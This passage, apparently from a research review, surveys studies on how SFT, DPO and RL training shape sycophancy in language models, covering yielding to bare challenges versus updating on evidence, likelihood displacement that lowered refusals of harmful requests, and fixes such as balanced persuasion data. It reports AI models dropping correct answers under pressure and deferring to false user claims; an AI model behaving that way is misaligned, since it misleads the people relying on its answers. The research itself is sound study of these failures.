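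Researchers built nine datasets of math problems, questions about a document, and writing instructions with constraints. In some, the good answers contained an irrelevant word or date that the bad answers lacked. In others, the good answers covered only a narrow range, such as math solutions that were all between 1 and 5. The pattern affected either 10% or 90% of the examples. The researchers trained three sizes of Llama model on every combination and tested the resulting 162 models on a wider range of questions.

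| Task and misleading pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, irrelevant word | 55 → 57 | 78 → 78 | 80 → 81 |
| Math, answers from 1 to 5 | 54 → 64 | 79 → 78 | 80 → 75 |
| Documents, irrelevant word | 47 → 47 | 31 → 31 | 31 → 31 |
| Documents, irrelevant date | 40 → 42 | 31 → 30 | 30 → 32 |
| Documents, answer always late in the text | 44 → 32 | 31 → 30 | 30 → 29 |
| Documents, good answer always "no answer" | 47 → 11 | 31 → 28 | 31 → 20 |

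*Accuracy in percent with the pattern in 10% and then 90% of the training data, averaged over three model sizes, from Shuieh and colleagues.*

DPO and KTO did much better than SFT in math. SFT did better on most of the document questions, typically scoring 40% to 48%, compared with 30% to 34% for DPO and KTO. The methods scored about the same on one of the writing instruction datasets, and nearly every model failed the other two.

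But most of these gaps are just as large when only 10% of the data is misleading, so the misleading patterns probably did not cause them. The change from 10% to 90% misleading data is more informative, and in the first four rows it is mostly small under every method. In the last two rows, SFT lost a lot of accuracy and DPO lost almost none. In the last row, the SFT models had presumably learned the blanket behavior of replying "no answer" to nearly everything.

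SFT trained the models more heavily than DPO did, so this result doesn't establish that comparing answers protects a model. SFT made three passes through the data, while DPO made one at a learning rate nearly seven times lower. The DPO models may have kept their accuracy because they changed less. Shuieh and colleagues don't report scores for the original models, which would settle this. They also measured only accuracy, and not, for example, how often a model adds a date where none belongs. The experiment therefore doesn't support a general ranking of the methods, and Shuieh and colleagues themselves conclude that the best choice depends on the task and the misleading pattern.

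### Sycophancy from neutral pairs

A more tightly controlled experiment shows that the comparison itself can teach an unwanted behavior. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that they all answer correctly, then replied with one of 11 challenges, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that an expert disagrees. None of the challenges named another answer or presented actual evidence. A model's rate of *sycophantic agreement*, a form of unsupported yielding, is the share of correct answers it drops.

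For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, this rate was 12.5% after SFT and 31.6% after DPO. It stayed at about that level through RL.

Nothing in the DPO data obviously taught this. Only 4% of the roughly 260,000 pairs were conversations with more than one turn. Among those, the researchers found just 11 in which the user corrected a fact, and both answers went along with the user in all 11. Preference data can also teach agreement more directly, when raters favor answers that share the user's view, but a judge model found no sign of that here, detecting agreement with the user's stated view in 5.9% of the better answers and 6.4% of the worse ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false claim by the user, it was the worse answer about nine times out of ten.

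The source was probably the models that wrote the answers. In about half of the pairs, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters wrote the better answer and one with 0.6 billion wrote the worse one. This method, called delta learning, relies on the larger model reliably writing better answers. But the models also differ in sycophancy. Under the same challenges, the large model abandons 13.6% of its correct answers and the small one 0.6%.

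Blank and colleagues trained the Olmo model on these pairs alone, and its rate rose to 35% (38% in the paper's detailed results). When they swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers counted as better, the rate fell to 0.6%. The prompts, answers and loss were the same in both runs, so the direction of the comparison must have caused the difference. The swap also lowered the model's accuracy on the full set of questions from 58% to 39%, partly because the model had picked up a wordy style and ran out of space before answering.

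### Why the student can exceed its teachers

The trained model became far more sycophantic than either Qwen model. Imitation would not explain this, but the DPO loss does. Suppose a model C writes every better answer and a model R writes every worse one, with probabilities p_C(y) and p_R(y). Given two answers y₁ and y₂, one from each model, the odds that C wrote y₁ are

( p_C(y₁) / p_R(y₁) ) ÷ ( p_C(y₂) / p_R(y₂) )

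DPO models the odds that y₁ is the better answer as exp( β ( s(y₁) − s(y₂) ) ). The two expressions match if β s(y) equals log( p_C(y) / p_R(y) ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The ideal student therefore multiplies its starting probability for each answer by ( p_C(y) / p_R(y) ) to the power 1/β, then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. Even an answer that C rarely gives becomes more likely if R gives it less often.

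This reasoning covers answers to the training prompts. Blank and colleagues tested whether something similar holds for sycophancy, which the training prompts don't bring out. They predicted the student's sycophancy rate from the log-ratio of the two teachers' rates, log(s_C / s_R), which is about 3.1 for the original Qwen pair. They trained 15 more students on answers from other pairs of Qwen, Llama and Olmo 2 models, and the log-ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' sycophancy (R² = 0.76).

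The exceptions suggest that sycophancy isn't the only relevant difference between the teachers. Training the student to prefer answers from Qwen's 14-billion-parameter model over those from its 4-billion-parameter model doubled the student's sycophancy rate to 24.5%, even though the larger model is slightly less sycophantic (5.3% versus 6.7%). Swapping the labels lowered the student's rate to 6.6%. Some other trait of larger or more capable teachers may contribute. But size can't be the whole explanation, because in the Olmo 2 family, preferring answers from the smaller, more sycophantic model raised the student's rate to 17.9%, while preferring the larger model's answers left it at 11.9%.

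Other contrastive losses had the same effect. With the full Olmo 3 preference data, six alternatives to DPO, including KTO and APO-zero, produced rates from 32% to 45%. The highest figure is unreliable because that model gave no recognizable answer about half the time, but another loss reached 44%. SFT on the better answers alone produced 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. The better answers therefore produce some of the effect alone, and comparing them with worse ones adds more.

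### A difference spread across the whole dataset

Developers may not be able to fix this sycophancy by removing a few bad examples. Blank and colleagues removed the 60,000 most suspicious pairs, which they picked out with a method that had worked for another unwanted behavior, but sycophancy did not fall. The rate rose gradually with the amount of data, from 14% with 10,000 randomly chosen delta-learning pairs to 27% with 50,000 and 33% with 100,000.

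Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found similar results in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. A judge model marked fewer than 1% of the pairs as sycophantic, and the marked answer was more often the worse of the pair. Filtering helped only slightly.

Fel and colleagues kept sycophancy close to its SFT level by changing the DPO loss. They found a direction in the SFT model's internal activity that separates sycophantic replies from others, then penalized the model during DPO whenever its preference for the better answer depended on that direction. The model kept the benchmark gains from DPO, and the method worked at 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Lowering the learning rate also reduced sycophancy, but the model also learned less of what DPO was supposed to teach.

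DPO evidently reinforces any consistent difference between the preferred and rejected answers, including a tendency that no training answer displays. That tendency can then appear in a kind of conversation that is rare in the training data. Nobody has yet identified what in the answers produces it. The data also contained hardly any objections, with or without evidence, so the model had almost nothing from which to learn that yielding should depend on evidence.

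The model trained with swapped labels didn't learn that distinction either. In another test, the challenges named a specific wrong option, again without evidence. The SFT model gave in 97.5% of the time and the DPO model 96.7%. The model with swapped labels, which almost never gave in to a bare challenge, still gave in to 82% of these. It had become less likely to give in to either kind of challenge, but the drop was much larger for bare challenges, even though neither kind offered a good reason to change the answer.

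### The case of Tülu 3

DPO can lower or raise a model's rate of sycophancy. In Tülu 3, the rate fell from 11.4% after SFT to 7.0% after DPO. The preference data contained answers from a varied pool of models, and a GPT model judged which were better. Blank and colleagues started from the same SFT checkpoint and kept the DPO prompts, but replaced the answers with ones from the large and small Qwen models. DPO then raised the rate to 27.0%.

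Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) independently found the same pattern in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They challenged models with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" and compared questions on which the models had started out about equally certain. Tülu 3 gave in most often after SFT and less often after DPO. In Olmo 2, the rate kept rising through SFT, DPO and the final stage. So DPO can raise or lower sycophancy, depending on the answers it compares.

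Using a judge does not fully prevent the increase. The judged half of Olmo 3's data, which drew on 23 models, raised the rate from 12.5% to 21.1%. Blank and colleagues suggest that more capable models tend both to be more sycophantic and to win the comparisons. They couldn't check whether this explains the difference from Tülu 3, because its developers did not specify which model wrote each answer.

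They recommend taking better and worse answers from models with similar levels of sycophancy. This controls only for a trait someone has thought to measure. Sampling both answers from the model being trained goes further, because neither answer then comes from a different model whose habits could carry over, but it can create another problem.

### When both answers lose probability

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tried to make Llama 3 8B Instruct refuse more harmful requests. They sampled two answers to each request from the model and labeled refusals as preferred. If both answers were refusals, or neither was, a reward model picked the better one. After they trained the model on these pairs with DPO, its refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. A small Gemma model's rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates dropped by similar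 amounts on held-out requests.

The model already refused most of the requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. Those pairs taught it which refusal was better, but not that refusing was better than complying. In a harmful case of likelihood displacement, DPO made the better refusal more likely relative to the worse one but lowered the probability of both, and some of the lost probability went to harmful answers that were not in the pair.

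Razin and colleagues reproduced the effect with one prompt and one-word answers. They trained a small Olmo model to prefer "No" to "Never" when asked whether it agreed with a statement. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the answers whose probability rose most.

For example, suppose the model places three answers on a scale of disagreement, with "Never" at 2, "No" at 1 and "Yes" at −1. Part of each answer's logit is its position multiplied by an internal number h, and training can change only h. Training can then favor "No" over "Never" only by lowering h. Lowering h by 2 changes the logit of "Never" by −4, "No" by −2 and "Yes" by +2.

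| Answer | Position on the scale | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (worse) | 2 | 10% | 0.4% |
| No (better) | 1 | 85% | 24% |
| Yes (unlabeled) | −1 | 5% | 76% |

The log-probability gap between "No" and "Never" has grown by 2, which lowers the DPO loss from 0.69 to 0.60 at β = 0.1. The loss has improved even though the model now usually agrees with a statement that both labeled answers rejected. The earlier refusal example could not show this because it allowed only two answers, so any probability one lost went to the other.

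A real model has thousands of internal numbers, but Razin and colleagues prove that a similar mechanism operates in a simplified model of training. Whatever the two answers share cancels out, so the update follows their difference, which may point toward an answer with the opposite meaning. The more similar the model's internal representations of the two answers are, the more probability the better answer tends to lose. When the researchers sorted real preference data by this similarity, the ranking exactly matched the amount of displacement, and training on the least similar pairs made the better answers more likely. The number of differing characters did not predict displacement.

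### How common and how harmful it is

Displacement is harmless if the probability goes to equally good answers. Razin and colleagues suspect this often happens in general instruction training, where DPO has worked well. Displacement is more dangerous when few answers are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which DPO made models worse at math and reasoning, where most alternatives to a correct answer are wrong.

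*DPO-Shift* (2025) found that better answers also lose probability on test pairs the model never trained on. More training doesn't necessarily reverse the drop. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.6% of the better answers that became less likely in the first pass through the data kept losing probability in each of the next three. A modified loss function, which pulls an answer back toward the reference model more strongly as its probability falls, reduced this to 4.2%. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that, in a small model, the lost probability went to outputs that were already likely.

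A common remedy is to add an SFT term that directly raises the better answer's probability. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used such a term, and the better answers lost little probability, but there was no run without the term for comparison. In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, the SFT term prevented the drop in refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers raised refusals further. This filter favored pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer, because those answers tended to be less similar than two of the same kind.

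This seems to conflict with the case for close pairs, and *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) notes that the literature gives contradictory advice on how different the two answers should be. The findings are compatible if the answers should differ clearly in the behavior and as little as possible in everything else. Two refusals with different wording don't differ in the behavior, while answers from a large and a small model differ in too many other ways. The light revisions by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also worked best with APO-zero, which counteracts displacement by raising the probability of the better answer.

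The same problem could arise on near misses, although Razin and colleagues did not test this. If both answers to a harmless request are helpful and differ only in how well they are written, DPO never compares helping with refusing, and some of the probability that both answers lose could go to refusals. DPO data could include a refusal as the worse answer to such requests, much as Mu and colleagues' corrected reward-model data did.

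## Can a model learn to yield to evidence but not to pressure?

Ma and colleagues measure unsupported yielding and rational updating separately. The yielding rate is the share of correct answers that a model abandons when the user merely objects, and the updating rate is the share of wrong answers that it corrects after reading evidence.

A test that measures only how much a model yields would reward stubbornness. *SWAY* (2026) introduces a measure of how far a user's phrasing shifts a model's position, and acknowledges that a model could score well by ignoring everything the user says. In its experiments, an instruction against sycophancy made Claude Haiku and Claude Opus more likely to disagree with the user.

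Which cue the model uses also matters. It could weigh the support a message offers or check the proposed answer against what it already knows. These cues usually agree, but they can conflict when a user is right without giving a reason or a credible source is wrong. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue for judging an update by the support available at the time, because a model has no answer key to consult. Most training experiments use an answer key to reward the true answer, so they may teach a model to rely on its own knowledge instead of weighing evidence.

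### Training in both directions

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues introduced two-sided training and called it *persuasion-balanced training*. They needed dialogues in which yielding is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so they had two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, debate trivia questions. Each model first answered alone, because a model that sees another's answer tends to adopt it. The models then took turns persuading and responding.

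At each turn, the researchers generated several replies under different instructions. Some told the persuader to argue from logic, emotion or its own credibility. One told the responder that the other speaker was always right, and another told it never to change its answer. Every reply opened a new branch, so each question grew into a tree of possible conversations, up to four turns long. A reply's score counts the correct answers it contains and leads to:

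score of a reply = (1 if its answer is correct, otherwise 0) + the scores of all replies directly after it

If the responder already has the right answer, a reply that defends it and leads to two more correct answers scores 3, while a reply that gives in and leads to none scores 0, so training favors the defense. When the responder is wrong, the same rule favors conceding. It can even favor a reply that only says "I disagree", if correct answers follow later. The researchers paired two replies only if they continued the same conversation, had different scores and gave different answers.

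Examples of rightly holding firm were more common, so the researchers discarded some to balance the two sides. They then ran 240 steps of SFT on the better replies, followed by DPO on the pairs. For comparison, they put *accept-only* and *resist-only* models through the same stages with matched amounts of data from one side. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the averages over three runs were:

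| Training data | Falsehoods adopted | Accuracy when it started right | Accuracy when it started wrong | Accuracy before and after "Are you sure?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 54.5% | 61.5% | 73.1% → 40.1% |
| Accept-only | 85.8% | 41.7% | 66.2% | 65.2% → 55.7% |
| Resist-only | 15.1% | 50.7% | 13.7% | 43.9% → 43.5% |
| Balanced | 22.7% | 80.4% | 68.7% | 73.2% → 73.4% |

*Results from Stengel-Eskin and colleagues. When the model started right, the other speaker argued for a wrong answer, and the reverse.*

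The resist-only model adopted falsehoods least often, but it also almost stopped accepting good corrections. Its accuracy on dialogues where it started out wrong fell from 61.5% to 13.7%. It was not better at keeping correct answers either, probably because in some runs it learned to refuse to answer questions at all. The change in accuracy on the "Are you sure?" test is also misleading by itself, because the resist-only model lost just 0.4 points when challenged but its accuracy had already dropped to 43.9% before the challenge.

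All three training sets went through the same SFT and DPO stages, so the large differences between the resulting models come from the data. The experiment can't show what DPO adds to SFT, because every trained model went through both. Two-sided data didn't help every model in both directions. After balanced training, Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 25.3% to 53.0% in dialogues where it started right, but fell from 65.6% to 59.2% in dialogues where it started wrong.

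The balance matters when models work together. In debates between the 70- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, the weaker model often lowered the stronger one's accuracy, depending on which spoke first. The difference in accuracy between the two speaking orders was 82% as large as the difference between the models on their own. After balanced training of the larger model, it was 18% as large.

### Plausibility as the cue

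Whether the balanced model switches answers seems to depend mainly on the probabilities it gives to its own answer and the proposed one. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used a simple classifier to predict when the 8-billion-parameter version would switch. With only those two probabilities, the classifier was 95.9% accurate. Adding how confident each speaker sounded, how much the model's answers varied, and whether the proposed answer was correct raised its accuracy to 96.4%.

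This policy is sensible for trivia, where a model can often recognize a right answer that it failed to produce. It should work less well when the model lacks the information to compare the answers, or when good evidence supports something the model rates as unlikely.

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions they often know little about. In its benchmark, DuET-PD, a model answers multiple-choice questions about professional subjects and safety, then faces three turns of argument against its answer. The messages promote a wrong option if the model was right and the correct option if it was wrong. Both kinds of message open by stating what the correct answer "actually" is, then either use the same six styles of appeal, such as logic, claimed evidence and expert endorsement, or simply repeat the answer. Because true and false messages have the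 same form, a model has to judge whether the proposed answer is correct.

The researchers used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B either on dialogues where it should resist, or on those plus a similar number where it should concede. They also trained on smaller portions of each dataset:

| Training data | Knowledge: right answers abandoned | Knowledge: wrong answers corrected | Safety: right answers abandoned | Safety: wrong answers corrected |
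|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 99% | 94% | 72% |
| Resist-only, all | 7% | 14% | 1% | 1% |
| Resist-only, one fifth | 72% | 92% | 14% | 65% |
| Two-sided, all | 74% | 89% | 14% | 70% |

*Results from Tan and colleagues after three turns of persuasion, rounded.*

Two-sided training did far better than resist-only training when both used all the data, but a resist-only model trained on about 5,400 examples performed almost the same as the two-sided model trained on about 48,000. On knowledge questions, the smaller run abandoned right answers slightly less often and corrected wrong ones slightly more often. On safety questions, it abandoned right answers about equally often and corrected somewhat fewer wrong ones, though this last difference is uncertain because the two models initially got only about 75 and 50 safety questions wrong. Much of the benefit of the two-sided data may be that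 it kept DPO from pushing the model too far toward resistance.

With the full two-sided data, the model learned to tell true corrections from false ones much better on safety questions than on knowledge questions. We can measure this with d′, used earlier for refusals, which here compares how often the model accepts true and false corrections. It rose from −1.0 to 1.6 on safety questions, but only from 0.4 to 0.6 on knowledge questions. The model could often learn to recognize the safe option, and its accuracy on safety questions before any persuasion rose from 72% to 89%. Its accuracy on knowledge questions stayed near 37%, so it often had little basis for deciding whether a correction was true.

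### The same examples under two losses

Ma and colleagues distinguish pressure from evidence by what the message contains. They also trained models on the same examples with both DPO and SFT, which makes their study unusually useful for separating the effect of the loss from the effect of the data.

The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 8B. The four datasets cover common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), facts about people and places, many of them obscure (PopQA), claims to judge true or false (EX-FEVER) and algebra problems (AQuA). In the pressure condition, the user proposes a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure. In the evidence condition, the prompt includes a reference note that supports the right answer. A variant presents the same note as something the user thinks.

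Before training, the Llama and Gemma models abandoned 50% to 74% of their correct answers under pressure, averaged over the datasets, and Qwen3 abandoned 17%. All four models corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong answers after reading the reference note. Presenting the note as the user's opinion lowered these correction rates by 7 to 15 points.

The researchers built two sets of response pairs from each model's own behavior. *Anti-pressure* pairs favor keeping a correct answer when the user objects, while *updating* pairs favor adopting the correct answer after reading evidence. A *joint* set combines them. They trained on each set with DPO, then repeated the training with SFT on the better answers alone, using the same optimization settings. For Llama 3.1 on the true-or-false claims, the changes were:

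| Training data | Yielding, DPO | Updating, DPO | Yielding, SFT | Updating, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 / −48.9 | −10.5 | −9.5 / −9.9 |
| Updating | +4.2 | −12.5 / +9.1 | 0.0 | −3.4 / +5.6 |
| Joint | −26.4 | +0.9 / +9.7 | −5.1 | −2.8 / +1.5 |

*Changes in percentage points, from Ma and colleagues. The updating columns give the result for a reference note, then for the same note as the user's opinion.*

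DPO on the anti-pressure pairs reduced yielding to pressure by 32.9 points, but it also reduced updating on evidence by about 50 points. The original model abandoned 91% of its correct answers under pressure and corrected 80% of its wrong ones after reading evidence. Since a true-or-false claim has only two possible answers, both figures measure how often the model switched. It switched after nearly any message, and training made it switch less after both pressure and evidence. Adding the updating pairs kept most of the reduction in yielding and eliminated the loss in updating.

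Ma and colleagues count how often such conflicts occur. When the training data covers one behavior, a trade-off means that training improved that behavior but made the other worse. With joint data, it means that at least one of the three measures improved and at least one got worse. Adding up their results for the four models gives:

| Training data | DPO | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-pressure | 9 of 12 | 9 of 13 |
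| Updating | 7 of 13 | 9 of 14 |
| Joint | 7 of 16 | 6 of 16 |

*Trade-offs across combinations of model and dataset. The anti-pressure and updating rows include only results where training improved its target behavior.*

The two losses give nearly the same results in every row, and both have the fewest trade-offs with joint data. SFT never trains on the worse answers, so comparing answers can't be causing the trade-off. One-sided data is a more likely cause, since a model trained only to keep its answers has no examples of when to change them. But the joint row uses a different rule, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

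These counts also don't reflect the size of the changes. In one SFT run on joint data, a drop of 0.3 points in one measure of updating counts as a trade-off, just as a drop of 50 points would. For Llama 3.1, anti-pressure DPO reduced yielding by an average of 32 points across the four datasets and updating from the reference note by 16, while SFT reduced them by 17 and 2. With joint data, DPO reduced yielding by 21 points and raised updating by 8, while SFT reduced yielding by 14 and raised updating by 4. DPO therefore harmed updating more than SFT did when trained on anti-pressure data alone, but improved both behaviors more when trained on joint data.

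That doesn't prove DPO amplifies the pattern in the training data more than SFT does, because the researchers did not compare the methods at equal reductions in yielding. The near tie supports the narrower conclusion that replacing SFT with DPO does not by itself make a model selective.

Qwen3 is an exception. Anti-pressure DPO made it yield more on all four datasets, by 5 to 17 points, while SFT on the same examples slightly reduced yielding on three of them. Likelihood displacement could be the reason. In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, DPO likewise weakened a behavior that the model already showed most of the time. But Ma and colleagues don't report whether the better answers lost probability. On joint data, DPO both reduced yielding and improved at least one measure of updating in 10 of 16 cases, compared with 13 for SFT, and Qwen3 accounts for most of that difference.

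Even from a perfect result on this test, we couldn't tell which cue the model uses, because pressure always promotes a wrong answer and evidence always supports the right one. The model could succeed by weighing the evidence or by checking each proposed answer against its own knowledge. To distinguish these, a test would need users who are right but give no reason, and notes that support a wrong answer. Ma and colleagues did not test false or conflicting evidence.

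### Do yielding and updating share the same machinery?

If a model uses the same internal components to respond to pressure and to evidence, training that weakens one response will tend to weaken the other. To look for such components, Ma and colleagues compared a model's internal activity with and without a follow-up message. They estimated how much each component's change in activity shifted the model's preference between the right answer and a wrong one.

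On the common misconceptions, the 50 most influential neurons for yielding and the 50 for updating shared 32 to 45 neurons, depending on the model. The equivalent lists of 50 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, shared 26 to 35. The researchers also calculated the average direction in which each message shifted the model's internal activity. The cosine between the two directions (1 if identical, 0 if unrelated) ranged from 0.40 to 0.84 across all models and datasets.

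These figures probably overstate how much the two behaviors share. Both comparisons use a conversation with no follow-up message as the baseline, so they include changes that any follow-up would cause, even a neutral remark. Lee (2026) gives another reason for caution in *Room to Reconsider*. Lee measured a cosine of 0.785 between directions associated with abandoning right answers and correcting wrong ones, but withdrew the result because randomly shuffling the labels still produced cosines of 0.6 to 0.9.

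Removing parts of a model gives stronger evidence that yielding to pressure and yielding to evidence are linked. Shapira and colleagues found a tiny set of weights in open models that supported deference to users' false claims, and set those weights to zero. The models deferred much less and kept most of their other abilities, but they also became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources.

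The same researchers found a similar link in commercial models. On questions where half of the user's suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a credible source instead, the rates were 27% and 98%. System prompts against sycophancy reduced both kinds of adoption, and the two reductions had a correlation of 0.87. Models were about as likely to follow a user's false claim when told that only an independent grader would see the answer, so seeking the user's approval did not seem to explain the deference.

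Ma and colleagues tried to separate yielding to pressure from updating on evidence by *steering*, which adds a chosen direction to the model's internal activity while it runs. They first subtracted from each direction the part it shared with the other. They called a result selective if yielding did not rise and both measures of updating improved. The subtraction increased the number of selective results from 5 to 10 out of 36. The best result for Llama 3.1 reduced yielding by 9.4 points and raised the two measures of updating by 4.5 and 1.5.

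These gains are modest and inconsistent. For Llama 3.1, the number of selective results fell from two to one, and Gemma's best result came without the subtraction. The tests covered only the common misconceptions and scored prewritten answers, so the models could not reason about the objection first.

### Room to reason

How much a model can reason before it answers again may matter a great deal. Lee asked models multiple-choice questions, objected to their answers without giving a reason, and varied how much they could write before giving a final answer. With a limit of 96 tokens, Qwen3 4B abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% and corrected 43.2%, and its overall accuracy rose by 5.7 points. An objection without evidence can therefore be useful because it gives the model a chance to check its work.

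Whether the objection helps overall depends on how often the model was right at first. If its initial accuracy is a, it corrects a share c of its wrong answers, and it abandons a share k of its right ones, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

This is positive when a is below c / (c + k). For Qwen3 4B with long replies, initial accuracy was 66%, below the threshold of 76%. A model with the same two rates but an initial accuracy above 76% would be less accurate after the objection.

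Lee also trained a classifier on the model's internal activity to predict which wrong answers the model would correct, then used the classifier to predict which right answers the model would abandon. This improved on predictions from the model's initial confidence alone when replies were short, but not when they were long. When Qwen3 4B had no room to reason, steering could stop it from abandoning right answers, but also reduced the share of wrong answers it corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%. The two behaviors may be easier to separate in a model that can reason before it answers, although Lee tested self-correction after a bare objection rather than updating on evidence.

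### Rewarding better reasoning

*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) trains a model's reasoning steps as well as its final answer. The method, SMART, first searches through many chains of reasoning for each question, trying more continuations where the model's next step is uncertain. It rewards each step for reducing the model's uncertainty about the correct answer, and rewards the whole chain if its final answer is right. It then trains the model on these chains using RL with a KL penalty.

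The researchers measured accuracy after a user challenged the model's initially correct answer. To test for overcorrection, they took 1,000 questions that the model had answered wrongly and had the user suggest the correct answer while admitting to being unsure:

| | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy after a challenge** | | | |
| No training | 12.4% | 13.2% | 18.3% |
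| SFT on SMART's reasoning data | 32.2% | 39.4% | 37.5% |
| GRPO | 36.6% | 45.2% | 30.8% |
| SMART | 51.6% | 59.6% | 50.2% |
| **Correct suggestions accepted** | | | |
| Step-by-step prompt, no training | 75.2% | 73.3% | 60.9% |
| SFT on anti-sycophancy data | 35.2% | 46.7% | 27.4% |
| GRPO | 47.8% | 50.2% | 35.9% |
| SMART | 72.1% | 79.6% | 64.8% |

*Results from Beigi and colleagues.*

SMART accepted far more correct suggestions than the SFT model did, but the comparison is not a fair test of RL against SFT. The SFT model in the lower half was trained on a different dataset, designed to teach disagreement with false claims, so one-sided data could explain its overcorrection. A fairer comparison would use a model trained with SFT on SMART's own reasoning data. The researchers report how well that model resists challenges, but not how often it accepts correct suggestions.

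RL alone probably doesn't prevent overcorrection, since the GRPO models accepted only 36% to 50% of the correct suggestions. SMART's search and its rewards for individual steps may matter more. RL beat SFT by 13 to 20 points on resisting challenges, where both did use the same reasoning data. The step rewards may explain part of this advantage, because they score how useful each part of a chain was, while SFT imitates the chains it trains on.

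The overcorrection test does not measure rational updating either, since a hesitant suggestion given without a reason provides little evidence. A model that accepts such suggestions when they are true and rejects them when they are false must be relying mostly on its own knowledge. SMART seems to help models use that knowledge, as balanced training did on trivia. But it also lowered Llama 2's and Qwen2.5's scores on tests of coding, math and general knowledge by between 0.6 and 2.9 points.

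### Rewarding the use of evidence

*Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) uses training data designed to make evidence the deciding cue. For each question, the researchers generated two passages that support opposite answers. They combined each passage with three levels of pressure, always toward the same one of the two answers. The pressure agrees with the evidence in half of these prompts and contradicts it in the other half, so following the pressure is not a reliable strategy.

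The training used GRPO with a reward made up of several terms. The main terms compare each response with the answer to the same passage without pressure, and they raise the reward if the two agree and lower it if they contradict each other. Because the unpressured answer changes with the passage, a model can't get the full reward by always repeating one position. Another term penalizes both hedging and agreeing with the opinion that the pressure promotes.

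On average, seven models kept their unpressured position in 96.6% of responses to opinion questions, up from 94.2%, and in 97.2% of responses to factual ones, up from 96.1%. These gains are small, partly because the models already did well. In another test, where the user suggests a wrong answer, deference fell by 16 or 17 percentage points in all five models. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 71.5% to 55.0%, which is still high.

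The SFT stage before RL appeared to make the model yield more to pressure. Under the strongest pressure on opinion questions, Llama 3.1 8B kept its position 88.7% of the time before training, 74.1% after SFT and 95.2% after RL. Mohsin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on good examples alone weakens a model's sensitivity to context. But none of the SFT prompts contained pressure, while most of the RL prompts did, so the difference between the two stages could come from the prompts rather than the loss.

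Some of the paper's figures are also unreliable. Its measure of how strongly the responses change with the evidence is defined as an average probability, which cannot be negative, but the reported value after SFT is negative. Four of the scores for Llama 3.1 after RL are identical for factual and opinion questions. A cleaner experiment would compare RL with SFT on the same pressured prompts, using the unpressured answers as the SFT targets.

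## Does reinforcement learning teach when to act better than imitation does?

Many researchers expect RL to make a behavior depend on context more reliably than SFT does. Much of that expectation goes back to *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (January 2025), in which Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks where a rule in the prompt determines the right answer. In a card game, the model had to combine four card values to make 24. The training prompts said that the jack, queen and king each counted as 10, and the test prompts said that they counted as 11, 12 and 13. In a navigation task, the model followed directions through city streets. The training prompts used compass directions such as "north", and the test prompts used relative ones such as "left".

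The stated rule is the cue in both tasks. A model that reads it will adapt to the change, while one that has memorized that a king is worth 10 will not. The researchers gave the model some initial SFT and then continued from the same checkpoint with either more SFT or RL, using equal amounts of computation:

| Test under the changed rule | Shared start | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
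| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

*Share of card games solved and of navigation steps chosen correctly, from Chu and colleagues.*

RL also did better when only the appearance of the task changed. The model that both methods started from solved 23.6% of games with red suits. After training on black suits, the RL model solved 41.2% of the red-suit games, while the SFT model solved 13.7%.

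In most of the table, the loss from SFT is much larger than the gain from RL. The rule never changed during training, so nothing in either run favored reading it over remembering it. RL therefore seems mainly to have preserved an ability the model already had, while SFT destroyed it.

Part of RL's gain also depended on letting the model try again after a program checked its answer and reported the result. With only one round of checking, RL improved performance on the card game's new rule by 0.48 points, compared with 5.99 points with ten rounds. RL also needed the right amount of initial SFT. Without any, the model wrote long, rambling answers that the program couldn't grade. After too much SFT, the model kept applying the training rule, and RL could not undo this.

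### Varying the rule during training

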